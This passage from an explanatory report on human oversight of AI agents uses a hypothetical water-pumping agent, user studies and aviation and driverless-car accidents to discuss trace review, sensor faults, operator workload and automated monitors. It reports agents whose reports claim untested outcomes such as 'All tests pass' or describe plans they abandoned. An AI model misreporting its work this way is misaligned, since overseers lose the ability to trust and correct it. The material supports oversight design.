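
The source of the ticks may be part of the explanation. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand and followed the agent's trace, including its mistakes, so the interface displayed a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green ticks added to the false confidence. Many participants also looked up the answers themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

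A list of assumptions can help a reviewer decide what to check, but someone still has to check it. At the pumping station, an engineer who reads "Assumed that the low inlet flow at 02:10 was a sensor glitch" has something to investigate, but would have a reason to move on if they saw a green tick beside "Inlet flow adequate" instead.

### When the person looks only where the agent looks

The agent can also take over from the person in choosing what to examine. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using imitation shopping, video and social media sites. Each site contained one of 16 manipulative designs, such as an already ticked box that gives consent to share data. An agent that leaves the box ticked and presses "continue" has taken an ordinary step towards finishing its task.

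Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight others by watching recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could pause the recording or skip the rest to show that they disagreed with the agent. Overseers avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone on ten of the designs, equally often on four, and less often on two. With the ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% among people working alone to 80% among overseers, but it fell from 40% to 25% when a site misleadingly suggested that users had to register.

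Human vigilance doesn't explain all of the improvement. Tang and colleagues chose Operator because it was the most cautious of six agents, and in their earlier tests it had stopped to ask the user about the ticked box. Participants also tended to end a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. That counted as avoiding the manipulation even if they hadn't recognised it. Stopping at the first surprise does little harm in a shopping task, but at a waterworks it could interrupt the supply.

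Participants also noticed less on the page when overseeing the agent, reporting no manipulation in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent selected. One said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left them less attention for the page. The recordings may have made this worse, since participants couldn't click on anything the agent had passed over.

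An operator who follows an agent's work on pump 2 could miss a falling tank level in the same way. Everything in the agent's record might be true and relevant to pump 2, but the record contains nothing about the tank because the agent never opened the tank display. To notice the fall, the operator has to look at a part of the plant that the record does not mention. This is harder when the agent and the operator depend on the same faulty instrument, as the next section explains.

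### What to put in a trace

Much of this reviewing happens after the work is finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee agents before, during and after a task. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises that research, reporting that the developers did little live monitoring and relied more on later review. In a later review, the trace may be the only evidence the reviewer sees.

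It is sensible to record everything agents do, but not to display it all. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. Passi and Singh recommend that designers select the cues that would let a person recognise a failure in time to act on it.

The agent's own report of its work is much shorter than the action log but a poor substitute for it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with action logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions and found that the average report mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable when a typical session has 59 actions and a typical report makes four claims. Reports were barely less complete for sessions whose code a developer later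 corrected, so a reviewer can't treat an incomplete report as a warning.

When the agent followed its plan, its report tended to match the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan instead. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so the measure is coarse. The result doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone, but an engineer who reads only the report could believe that the agent had done what it planned.

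Some reports also contained conclusions that the agent had not done the work to support. One ended with "All tests pass", although the log showed that the agent had only searched the test files and never run a test. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest displaying the plan, the log and the report together, and marking any claimed outcome that has no verifying action in the log.

It is hard to decide whether an action really verified something. For *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently read 40 traces and judged, among other things, whether the agent had genuinely checked its work. Their agreement on this question, measured by kappa, was 0.29, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A log can show that the agent ran a test, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the test could have exposed the error, and many of the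 Python programmers misjudged this.

Wu and colleagues had more success with a graph of the completed run. Their tool, Trace2Flow, draws each step as a box and the data passing between steps as lines. A reviewer can open a box to see the step's input and output, and can rerun the step. In a study of 20 regular users of AI agents, participants were better at finding errors with the graph than without it. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence.

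This result may not conflict with the flowchart's poor result, because the two studies made different comparisons. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the flowchart with other summaries, while Wu and colleagues compared the graph with having no graph. Trace2Flow also showed reviewers the data at each step, whereas the flowchart linked selected steps to screenshots. A diagram probably helps most when people use it to find evidence instead of treating its neat sequence of boxes as the evidence.

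For the engineer who reviews the pumping station each morning, the first screen could be very short:

| Setting | Last value set by an engineer | Value now | Limit | Changes by the agent since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside pressure | 4.00 bar | 5.11 bar | 5.00 bar | 5 |
| Main setpoint | 6.0 bar | 6.0 bar | 5.5 to 6.5 bar | 0 |
| Low-inlet interlock, pump 2 | On | On | Must stay on | 0 |

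The engineer could find the problem in seconds without reading the log. As with approval prompts, the values should come from the plant, not from the agent. Below them, the screen could list the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant readings, followed by the full log for anyone who needs to investigate.

### Four rules for reviewers

This screen already follows some of the rules that a reviewer needs for locally reasonable actions. The evidence behind the rules is uneven.

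| Rule | Example at the pumping station | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Check the resulting state against fixed limits | Compare 5.11 bar with the 5-bar limit, whatever the size of the last step | Not directly. The participants of Dissanayake and colleagues readily spotted faulty code when it failed a visible check |
| Review the cumulative change | Measure the rise from the 4 bar that engineers set, not from yesterday's pressure | No. The case for it is the arithmetic |
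| List the agent's assumptions | "Assumed that the low-flow reading was a glitch" | Yes, in two small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Accuracy on wrong results was higher in the first, but reviewers caught no more errors in the better-controlled second |
| Seek evidence that the agent did not select | Read a gauge on the estate that the agent's report never mentions | Partly. Wu and colleagues found that people who compared several sources did better, but nobody assigned reviewers at random to do so |

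Fixed limits, like any list of hazards, cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of. They can also falsely reassure people, as the supplied checks did for the programmers who took a pass as proof that the code was correct. The screen should therefore show what was checked, for example "3 settings within limits", instead of a general message such as "All normal".

To review cumulative change, the owner has to choose a baseline that the agent can't move. If the baseline resets every Monday, the agent can add 5% a week indefinitely without breaking a weekly limit. A better rule is to reset it only after an engineer has reviewed and accepted the total. Some totals will be large for good reasons, such as a dry summer, and the engineer can record the reason when approving the new baseline.

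An agent's stated assumptions are most useful when they are specific enough for a reviewer to test. "Assumed normal demand" is too vague, but a reviewer can check "assumed that demand on the estate is within 10% of last week's" against a meter. A short list of assumptions shouldn't reassure the reviewer, because the agent may have left out the one that matters most, especially if it never considered an alternative.

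Independent evidence takes the most time to collect, so a reviewer can't seek it for every action. They could choose one important claim per shift and check it against something outside the agent's record. If the agent reports that the higher pressure has fixed the weak showers on the hillside, the engineer can look at the complaints log or ring a resident. Ordinary software can do a good job of comparing pressures with limits and adding up changes, which would leave the engineer time for these checks.

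## Noticing that an agent has misread its sensors

An agent can respond correctly to its instruments and still cause an accident if one of them is wrong. At the pumping station, speeding up the pumps would be the right response if the pressure really were 5.2 bar, as the stuck sensor indicates. An operator who checks the agent's work against the same reading will probably approve it.

Reading the trace more carefully won't help. The operator needs evidence about the main that didn't come through the stuck sensor.

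### Failed sensors, wrong interpretations and hidden disagreements

The sensor is stuck, so the reading itself is wrong. A second gauge on the main would reveal this as soon as the two readings differed.

In other cases the sensor readings are correct but the agent misinterprets them. Suppose a water main breaks at five in the morning. Flow rises and pressure falls, and the agent mistakes this for an early breakfast peak in demand. It speeds up the pumps, which pushes more water out through the break. A second flow meter would show the same rise, so the operator needs a different kind of evidence to recognise the mistake, such as a phone call from a resident with a flooded cellar.

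The display can also hide a disagreement between instruments. If one gauge reads 5.2 bar and another reads 7.4, an operator whose screen displays only their average will see a normal 6.3, even though the station already has the two readings that would reveal the problem.

Investigators have found versions of all these problems in cars and aircraft. The car in the first accident below chose its own actions, much as an AI agent does. The aircraft systems followed fixed rules, but their pilots had the same difficulty as an agent's monitor in recognising that a machine was responding to false information.

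### Tempe: working sensors and a wrong interpretation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last few seconds:

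| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it predicted she would go | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Looking down |
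| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but she was already partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Hears the first alert |

The car reported no sensor faults, and its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object with no record of movement while she walked across the road. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians.

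The operator could see the road through the windscreen, which was a better source of evidence than the car's software. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view of the woman during those 5.6 seconds. Allowing for a bend in the road, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding. This operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Drivers in the simulator studies missed some hazards even when watching was their only task, so an attentive operator might also have missed the woman.

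The car's tablet would not have helped the operator much, since it displayed the route and the car's movement. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, yet the car gave no alert until the second was over.

The software could have alerted the operator earlier. From 3.8 seconds before the impact, it was switching repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown object". A warning then that its classification was unstable would have left the operator a few seconds instead of a fifth of a second. But if the software also kept reclassifying harmless objects, such as bushes and parked vans, operators would soon have ignored the warning.

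The car also had a second system that might have prevented the death. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the accident with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and begun braking 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

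Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars so that both systems could run together.

### The 737 MAX: one false reading and many alarms

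The pilots in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes were paying attention, but they had to trace a confusing set of alarms to one false reading. A sensor on each side of the aircraft's nose measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the angle passed a threshold, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS was simple automation with no goals or plans, and it used only one of the two sensors at a time.

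On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right one throughout the flight. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, the difference was about 59°. MCAS responded to the false readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Comparing the two sensors would have revealed the problem. Lion Air's aircraft recorded both readings, but it had no angle-of-attack display and no working alert for a disagreement between the sensors. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the false reading set off several other warnings instead. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages appeared about disagreements between the airspeed readings and between the altitude readings, but none of these warnings identified the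 fault that caused them all.

Lion Air's first officer tried to get independent evidence by asking an air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transmitter, so the controller's answer could not establish which of the two altimeters was right. An operator at the pumping station would make the same mistake by phoning head office to confirm the pressure if head office's screen got its data from the stuck sensor.

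The Lion Air pilots had just over nine minutes between the first nose-down command and the end of the recording. They countered MCAS more than 20 times in the last six minutes but did not switch off the motor that moved the stabiliser. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew noticed the stabiliser moving by itself, switched off the motor after 3 minutes 40 seconds, and landed safely.

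The earlier crew had an advantage because an engineer had told them about recent faults and that the sensor had been replaced. After landing, they reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes but not the shaking column or the switch they had used, so the next crew lacked the most useful information. If an operator discovers at night that a gauge is wrong, the note for the morning shift should describe the fault, what the agent did and how the operator stopped it.

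Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted stabiliser movements and respond immediately. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly instead of feeding the aircraft a false angle-of-attack reading. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop but got none of the alarms that such a reading would have set off. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alarms at once.

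The crew of the Ethiopian aircraft understood the problem but could not save the plane. They discussed the switches and turned off the stabiliser motor, but the stabiliser was still pointing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The recorder's data suggest that the motor was on again 32 seconds before impact. The crew made two brief attempts to raise the nose, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

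Investigators still disagree about why this aircraft's sensor failed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that the Ethiopian investigators blamed the crash on MCAS commands caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. The NTSB objected that their report left out evidence that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. It also noted that Boeing had given airlines information about MCAS four months before this second crash. The manuals had not mentioned MCAS before the first crash.

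A crew can learn the pattern of a system like MCAS because it repeats the same command for the same reason. An AI agent responding to a false pressure reading might instead speed up a pump, then open a valve, then start another pump. Each action would look like a new decision, and the agent might give a convincing reason for it, so an operator may find it harder to trace the actions back to a single sensor.

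### Air France 447: instruments that failed together

The automation on Air France flight 447 did better than MCAS, because it stopped controlling the aircraft when its airspeed readings disagreed. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the conclusion of the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, that the measured speeds became temporarily inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft. Two co-pilots were in charge because the captain had left the cockpit. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people on board.

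The co-pilots could see that something was wrong with the speed readings. The left display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the standby reading fell a few moments later. Pilots use the standby instrument when they doubt their main displays, but it depended on a probe in the same icy air. Trusting any reading that two instruments shared would have been dangerous here, because two blocked probes can produce the same false speed.

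The co-pilots could still have worked out what the aircraft was doing from instruments that don't depend on the pitot probes. The attitude display shows whether the nose is up or down, and the altimeter shows whether the aircraft is descending. A stall warning also sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. Even so, the chief investigator said that the co-pilots never understood that the aircraft was in a stall (DW, *Pilot error, sensors blamed*, 2012).

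The BEA found that the failure messages, which appeared one after another, did not help the crew quickly diagnose the blocked probes or find the right procedure. It recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning. A clearer message might not have been enough, because the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeeds. They had to take over suddenly from automation that had been doing the work, a problem Bainbridge described.

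When an agent at a pumping station detects a faulty sensor, it should send the operator a specific message, such as "Pressure gauges A and B disagree. Pump speed held. Check gauge C", rather than simply hand over the pumps with the message "Control fault". The operator then knows what happened and what to do next, and holding the pump speed gives them time to read the message.

### A driverless taxi on a closed road

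The Tempe car and the aircraft each had someone at the controls who could check other evidence. A driverless taxi has no such person. In a hypothetical case, one enters a stretch of freeway that road crews have closed, then tries to get around police cars holding back traffic.

If a self-driving car tries to get around police cars that are closing a road, it has probably misinterpreted them rather than failed to detect them. The software may be treating them as obstacles in an open road.

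A driverless taxi's software may classify a road that police have closed as open while nobody in the taxi is watching the road. The police officers could easily notice the mistake, but their job is to hold back traffic, not to monitor the taxi's software. Remote staff who step in only when a car requests help would not reliably catch the mistake either, because a car that has classified the road as open may never request it.

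Checking the car's own map or camera labels might not reveal the error if they contain the same mistake. It would be better to compare each car's route with the road authority's list of closures and alert a person when a car enters a closed road. This would miss closures the authority had not yet listed, so someone would also need a quick way to act on a call from an officer at the scene.

### Choosing what else the monitor can see

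For the pumping station's owner, there are four main ways to give the operator evidence that the agent's picture is wrong:

| Option | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An independent sensor | The first sensor has failed | The same fault may affect both |
| A direct view of the process | The agent misinterprets a correct reading | The operator has to be looking, and much of the plant is out of sight |
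| An alert when sources disagree | The display would otherwise hide the difference | It may not reveal which source is right |
| A display of the agent's uncertainty | The evidence is ambiguous | The agent may be certain and wrong |

If the station already has two gauges, the owner should probably start with the alert, because it needs little new equipment. The alert's threshold matters because gauges never agree exactly. If each gauge's readings vary randomly around the true pressure with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and the software compares them once a minute, an alert at a difference of 0.3 bar would go off by chance about 50 times a day. An alert at 0.6 bar would do so about once a month. It would still catch the stuck sensor when the true pressure reached about 5.8 bar, far below the 8 bar at which the main may burst.

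Real gauges also drift over months, so the owner would need to set the threshold from the station's own records. Showing both readings and the difference between them at all times would help the operator see a slow drift before any alert.

It is harder to give operators a direct view of water in a pipe than of a road. The station could have a camera on pump 2 and a mechanical gauge that an operator can walk over and read. For the broken main, the best direct evidence may be a call from a resident or a maintenance crew. Whoever takes the call should be able to pass it straight to the control room, since the agent's display may show nothing unusual for that time of day.

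Displaying the agent's uncertainty would have been most useful in Tempe, where the classification kept changing. It would help little with the stuck sensor, which produces a clear and steady number. That steadiness is suspicious, because the pressure in a working main moves up and down slightly as people open and close taps. Software could flag any reading that hasn't changed by a hundredth of a bar in ten minutes. This check takes little computation and doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty.

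### A second gauge that cannot fail in the same way

Suppose the owner fits a second pressure gauge to the same narrow pipe that connects the first to the main. If the water in that pipe freezes, both gauges stay at 5.2 bar while the pressure in the main climbs, and the disagreement alert does not trigger because their readings match. The operator is worse off in one respect, since the second gauge seems to confirm that the first is right.

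Reliability engineers allow for this by estimating what share of failures come from a cause that affects both instruments. If each gauge has a probability *p* of failing on a given night, and a share β of failures affects both, then:

probability that both fail ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

If each gauge fails on one night in 1,000 and the failures are independent (β = 0), both will fail on the same night about once every 2,700 years. If a tenth of the failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), it will happen about once every 27 years. A company with 30 such stations could then expect it about once a year. Buying more reliable gauges would help less than removing the shared causes.

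The owner should therefore connect the second gauge to the main at a different point, preferably indoors or well insulated. It should have its own power supply, and its reading should reach the operator's screen without passing through the agent's software. Using a different make of gauge would also protect against a design fault. Maintenance can also make both gauges wrong at once, for instance if a technician adjusts them on the same day against the same faulty reference. Lion Air's false reading came from a replacement sensor an engineer had fitted the day before the crash, so it makes sense to service the two gauges on different days and compare them afterwards.

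When two independent gauges disagree, the operator may not know which one to trust. A third gauge would help, and so would checking the readings against the pump's speed. A pump's pressure rises roughly with the square of its speed, so a 10% increase in speed should raise a pressure of 5.2 bar to about 6.3. If the agent has sped up the pump by 10% and one gauge still reads 5.2 while the other reads 6.3, the first has probably stuck. If both still read 5.2, either both gauges have failed or a lot of water is escaping, and a flow meter can help the operator tell which.

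The operator may need several minutes to work out whether the agent has misread its sensors. Until then, the station's control software should block any further increase in pump speed, because the agent could otherwise burst the main while the operator is still comparing gauges.

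## Setting how many agents one person supervises

The number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each agent can safely run alone and how long the operator needs to deal with it. If a water company has each operator supervise agents at several pumping stations, an operator who spends ten minutes working out which of two pressure gauges has stuck at one station can't watch the others in that time.

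Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this into a formula for robots. They call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time/interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working again. The "plus one" is the robot the person is dealing with while the others run by themselves.

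Suppose each pumping-station agent runs alone for 13 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The fan-out is 13/2 + 1 = 7.5, so one operator could supervise at most seven agents, with almost no time for anything else. If the company wants its operators to be busy only 70% of the time, the limit falls to about five (7.5 × 0.7 = 5.25). Ten agents would need 133% of the operator's time, because each takes 2 minutes in every 15. The operator would then keep some agents waiting or check each request less carefully.

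### Why five may be too many

These averages don't show that requests arrive unevenly. The table below uses a standard queueing model in which agents make requests independently and at random, and the times vary around the same averages of 13 and 2 minutes.

| Agents | Share of the operator's time demanded | Requests that arrive while the operator is busy | Requests that wait more than 3 minutes |
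|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 26% | 7% |
| 5 | 67% | 50% | 19% |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 36% |
| 10 | 133% | 90% | 68% |

With five agents, the operator gets about 18 requests an hour, and three or four of those requests wait for more than three minutes, the longest pump 2 can survive without water. Real requests would probably bunch together more, because a storm or a faulty software update can affect every station at once. If all five agents asked for help together, the last would wait eight minutes before the operator looked at its request.

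Olsen and Goodrich warn that interaction time also grows with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If recalling a station's state adds one minute to every request, fan-out falls from 7.5 to 5.3. An operator who is busy 70% of the time could then supervise only three agents.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots one person can supervise. Those models don't distinguish between how long a robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the person's estimate, the further below that limit they fall. For example, an operator who distrusts a reliable station will waste time checking it.

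A bigger problem with counting requests, for someone who has to catch misbehaviour, is that an agent may not ask for help when it goes wrong. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end. The agent with the stuck pressure sensor may not ask either, because it has no indication that anything is wrong.

The operator therefore has to check every station without waiting for a request. If each station needs a 30-second check every five minutes, each agent takes another 10% of the operator's time, or about 23% in total, so an operator who is busy 70% of the time can supervise three agents. A pump that can be wrecked in three minutes could still be wrecked between checks, so it needs an automatic cut-out however few agents the operator supervises.

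### Developers and scientists mostly check afterwards

People who supervise AI agents rarely watch them continuously. The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed in July and August 2025 described four kinds of oversight. They set limits beforehand, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent, often dividing it into small pieces they could test separately. They occasionally monitored the agent in real time, and they reviewed its output afterwards.

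Most of the developers did not deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked, and those who looked at it only skimmed. Some noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, so one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Dhanorkar and Passi suggest that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small and finished quickly. A developer can also throw away bad code, an option a water company doesn't have after an hour of pumping at the wrong pressure.

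Interaction time should include planning and review, because leaving them out would greatly overstate the fan-out. Some developers felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One spent a long time on a font size change because they hadn't written the code. Others saved time by assuming that the agent had followed its plan, or that passing tests meant the code was correct. Shortcuts like these raise the calculated fan-out without helping the person catch more errors.

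All 17 developers were experienced users of agents, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews describe in detail how such people work, but they don't measure how many errors anyone caught.

The biologists whom Passi and Singh observed also ran set tasks and then examined the results and logs, rather than watching their agents continuously. This is how they found the agent that had used one fly to represent the whole group. They debated how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions. With sparse instructions, the agent had to make more assumptions, and it did slightly worse in one small experiment. Detailed instructions made the agent more expensive to run, and the team's supervisor worried that the detail would reveal the solution.

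The scientists therefore had to give the agents their attention either before the run or after it. They were testing the agents, not relying on them, so a mistake they found the next day did little harm.

### Forty-three cars for each remote assistant

Driverless-car companies have far more vehicles than remote staff. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. The number of cars on the road per assistant is presumably lower.

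These assistants have a different job from a human monitor. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff at the self-driving truck company Aurora give advice when a truck requests it. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's letter to US Senator Edward Markey describes a similar system. An assistant answers one car's request, usually within seconds, and then waits for a request from another. The car resolves most of its requests before anyone answers. Waymo also states that its assistants do not watch the cars to spot when one needs intervention.

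If each question took an assistant 30 seconds, one person could handle 43 cars only if each car ran for at least 21 minutes between questions. Outsiders can't check whether cars run that long, because all seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

The same report cites an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was extended. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Supervisors can therefore introduce errors as well as prevent them, which is a good reason not to increase the number of agents per person by rushing supervisors' answers.

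The companies also set different shift lengths. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's letter describes shifts of under eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company reports how often its staff make mistakes late in a shift.

Waymo's ratio of 43 vehicles to one person can make sense if a vehicle can recognise when it needs help and wait safely for an answer. The agent with the stuck sensor can do neither, so a water company shouldn't use that ratio to decide how many agents each operator can monitor.

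### Losing touch with the plant

An operator who supervises more stations will know less about the current state of each. Human-factors researchers call this loss of knowledge, together with the fading of skill that Bainbridge described, the "out-of-the-loop problem". It differs from automation complacency because an operator who is out of the loop may check every gauge and still not realise that a combination of readings means a broken main.

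Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system (software that applies specialist knowledge). When the system failed, poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions. The loss of awareness depended heavily on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that its most likely cause was the change from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

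Their result concerns decisions after a failure, so it is better evidence about taking over than about noticing that something is wrong. It also doesn't establish how quickly skills fade over months or years. More automation doesn't always reduce awareness. It improved awareness among Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear crews, although each crew had only one plant to follow.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

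Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the design of current agents makes the problem worse. As an agent does more of the work, its supervisor gets less practice weighing evidence and making decisions. The agent's display isn't designed around what a person needs to know, and a tired supervisor approves actions too easily. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success and train on them, later agents may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make those agents even harder to supervise.

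Older research on automation, including Bainbridge's work and the navigation experiment, supports the first part of this argument well. The evidence that AI agents have the same effect is much weaker. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but they weren't supervising an agent.

Their more direct evidence comes largely from developers' accounts of their own work, including the interviews by Dhanorkar and Passi. One of those developers had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit". That is a worrying way to review code, but it isn't an example of lost skill, because the developer had never been an expert in Go. Passi co-wrote the interview study, the laboratory fieldwork and the position paper, so agreement among the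 three is less persuasive than it would be if they came from independent teams.

Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that tested how well the same people caught an agent's errors before and after months of supervising one. They present the training loop as possible, not as something researchers have observed from start to finish.

They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise. This is a good reason to expect supervising an agent to be harder, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it over time. The older evidence makes some loss of skill likely, so an owner should plan for it but shouldn't assume that anyone knows how fast it will happen.

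### Keeping the operator able to step in

Manual practice is the most obvious remedy for fading skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, compares this with requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. In the navigation experiment, people who kept more control also kept more awareness, which gives the idea some support. But neither proposal includes a trial showing how much practice an agent's supervisor needs.

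Practice at the pumping station should include diagnosing faults as well as starting pumps by hand. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. An operator could write down why they think the pressure is falling before opening the agent's explanation, which would exercise their judgement during ordinary work.

Handover briefings help with the loss of current knowledge, though the evidence for this comes from accidents and experience, not from experiments with AI agents. The Lion Air crew lacked information that the previous crew could have passed on, and the operators Bainbridge described came in early to get a feel for their plant. At a pumping station, the outgoing operator should explain what each agent is trying to do, what it has changed and which instruments may be unreliable. Someone else should watch the stations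 during the briefing, or the outgoing operator should stay in charge until it is over.

Giving each operator fewer agents reduces waiting. In the queueing model, going from five agents to three cuts the share of requests that wait more than three minutes from 19% to 7%. The extra time may not improve the operator's decisions. In Yan's study of approval prompts, people who had fewer prompts spent longer on each one but refused no more of the overreaching actions. An operator with very little to do may also stop paying attention, so the company should use some of the spare time for manual practice and independent checks.

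Staggering routine requests costs less than hiring more operators. If five agents take turns requesting attention at three-minute intervals, and each request takes at most two minutes, no agent has to wait. This argument also rests on arithmetic, and it applies only to requests that the company can schedule. An agent that makes an unscheduled request should hold the plant in a safe state while it waits, much as Aurora's trucks pull off the road. Software can also filter out some requests, as the next section explains.

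The company could find its own limit by adapting a method described by Olsen and Goodrich, in which researchers add robots until the team's performance stops improving. In a simulator, the company would add stations one at a time and include a night when several need help at once. It should stop adding them as soon as the operator begins to answer late or overlook faults, even if the total work done is still rising.

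## Using automated checks to direct human attention

An operator who supervises several pumping stations can't read every command the agents give, but an automated check can examine each action before the agent takes it. The check lets most actions go ahead, blocks those the owner has ruled out, and holds a few doubtful ones until a person decides. The operator then reviews a short list of alerts instead of thousands of commands.

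The simplest check is a fixed rule, such as "block any setpoint above 6.5 bar unless an engineer's approval is on file". It gives the same result every time and the operator can see why, but it misses hazards that its designers did not list.

A statistical alarm compares the agent's behaviour with earlier runs that went well, and alerts the operator when the difference passes a threshold. Nobody has to predict the particular fault. But the alarm can go off falsely when a storm makes a sound agent behave unusually, and it can miss a faulty agent that does damage with an ordinary command.

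The owner can also have another AI model read each proposed action and judge whether the agent's instructions permit it. A model can apply an instruction like "leave the hillside estate alone until the joints are repaired", which is hard to turn into a threshold, but its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

### Why most alerts are false

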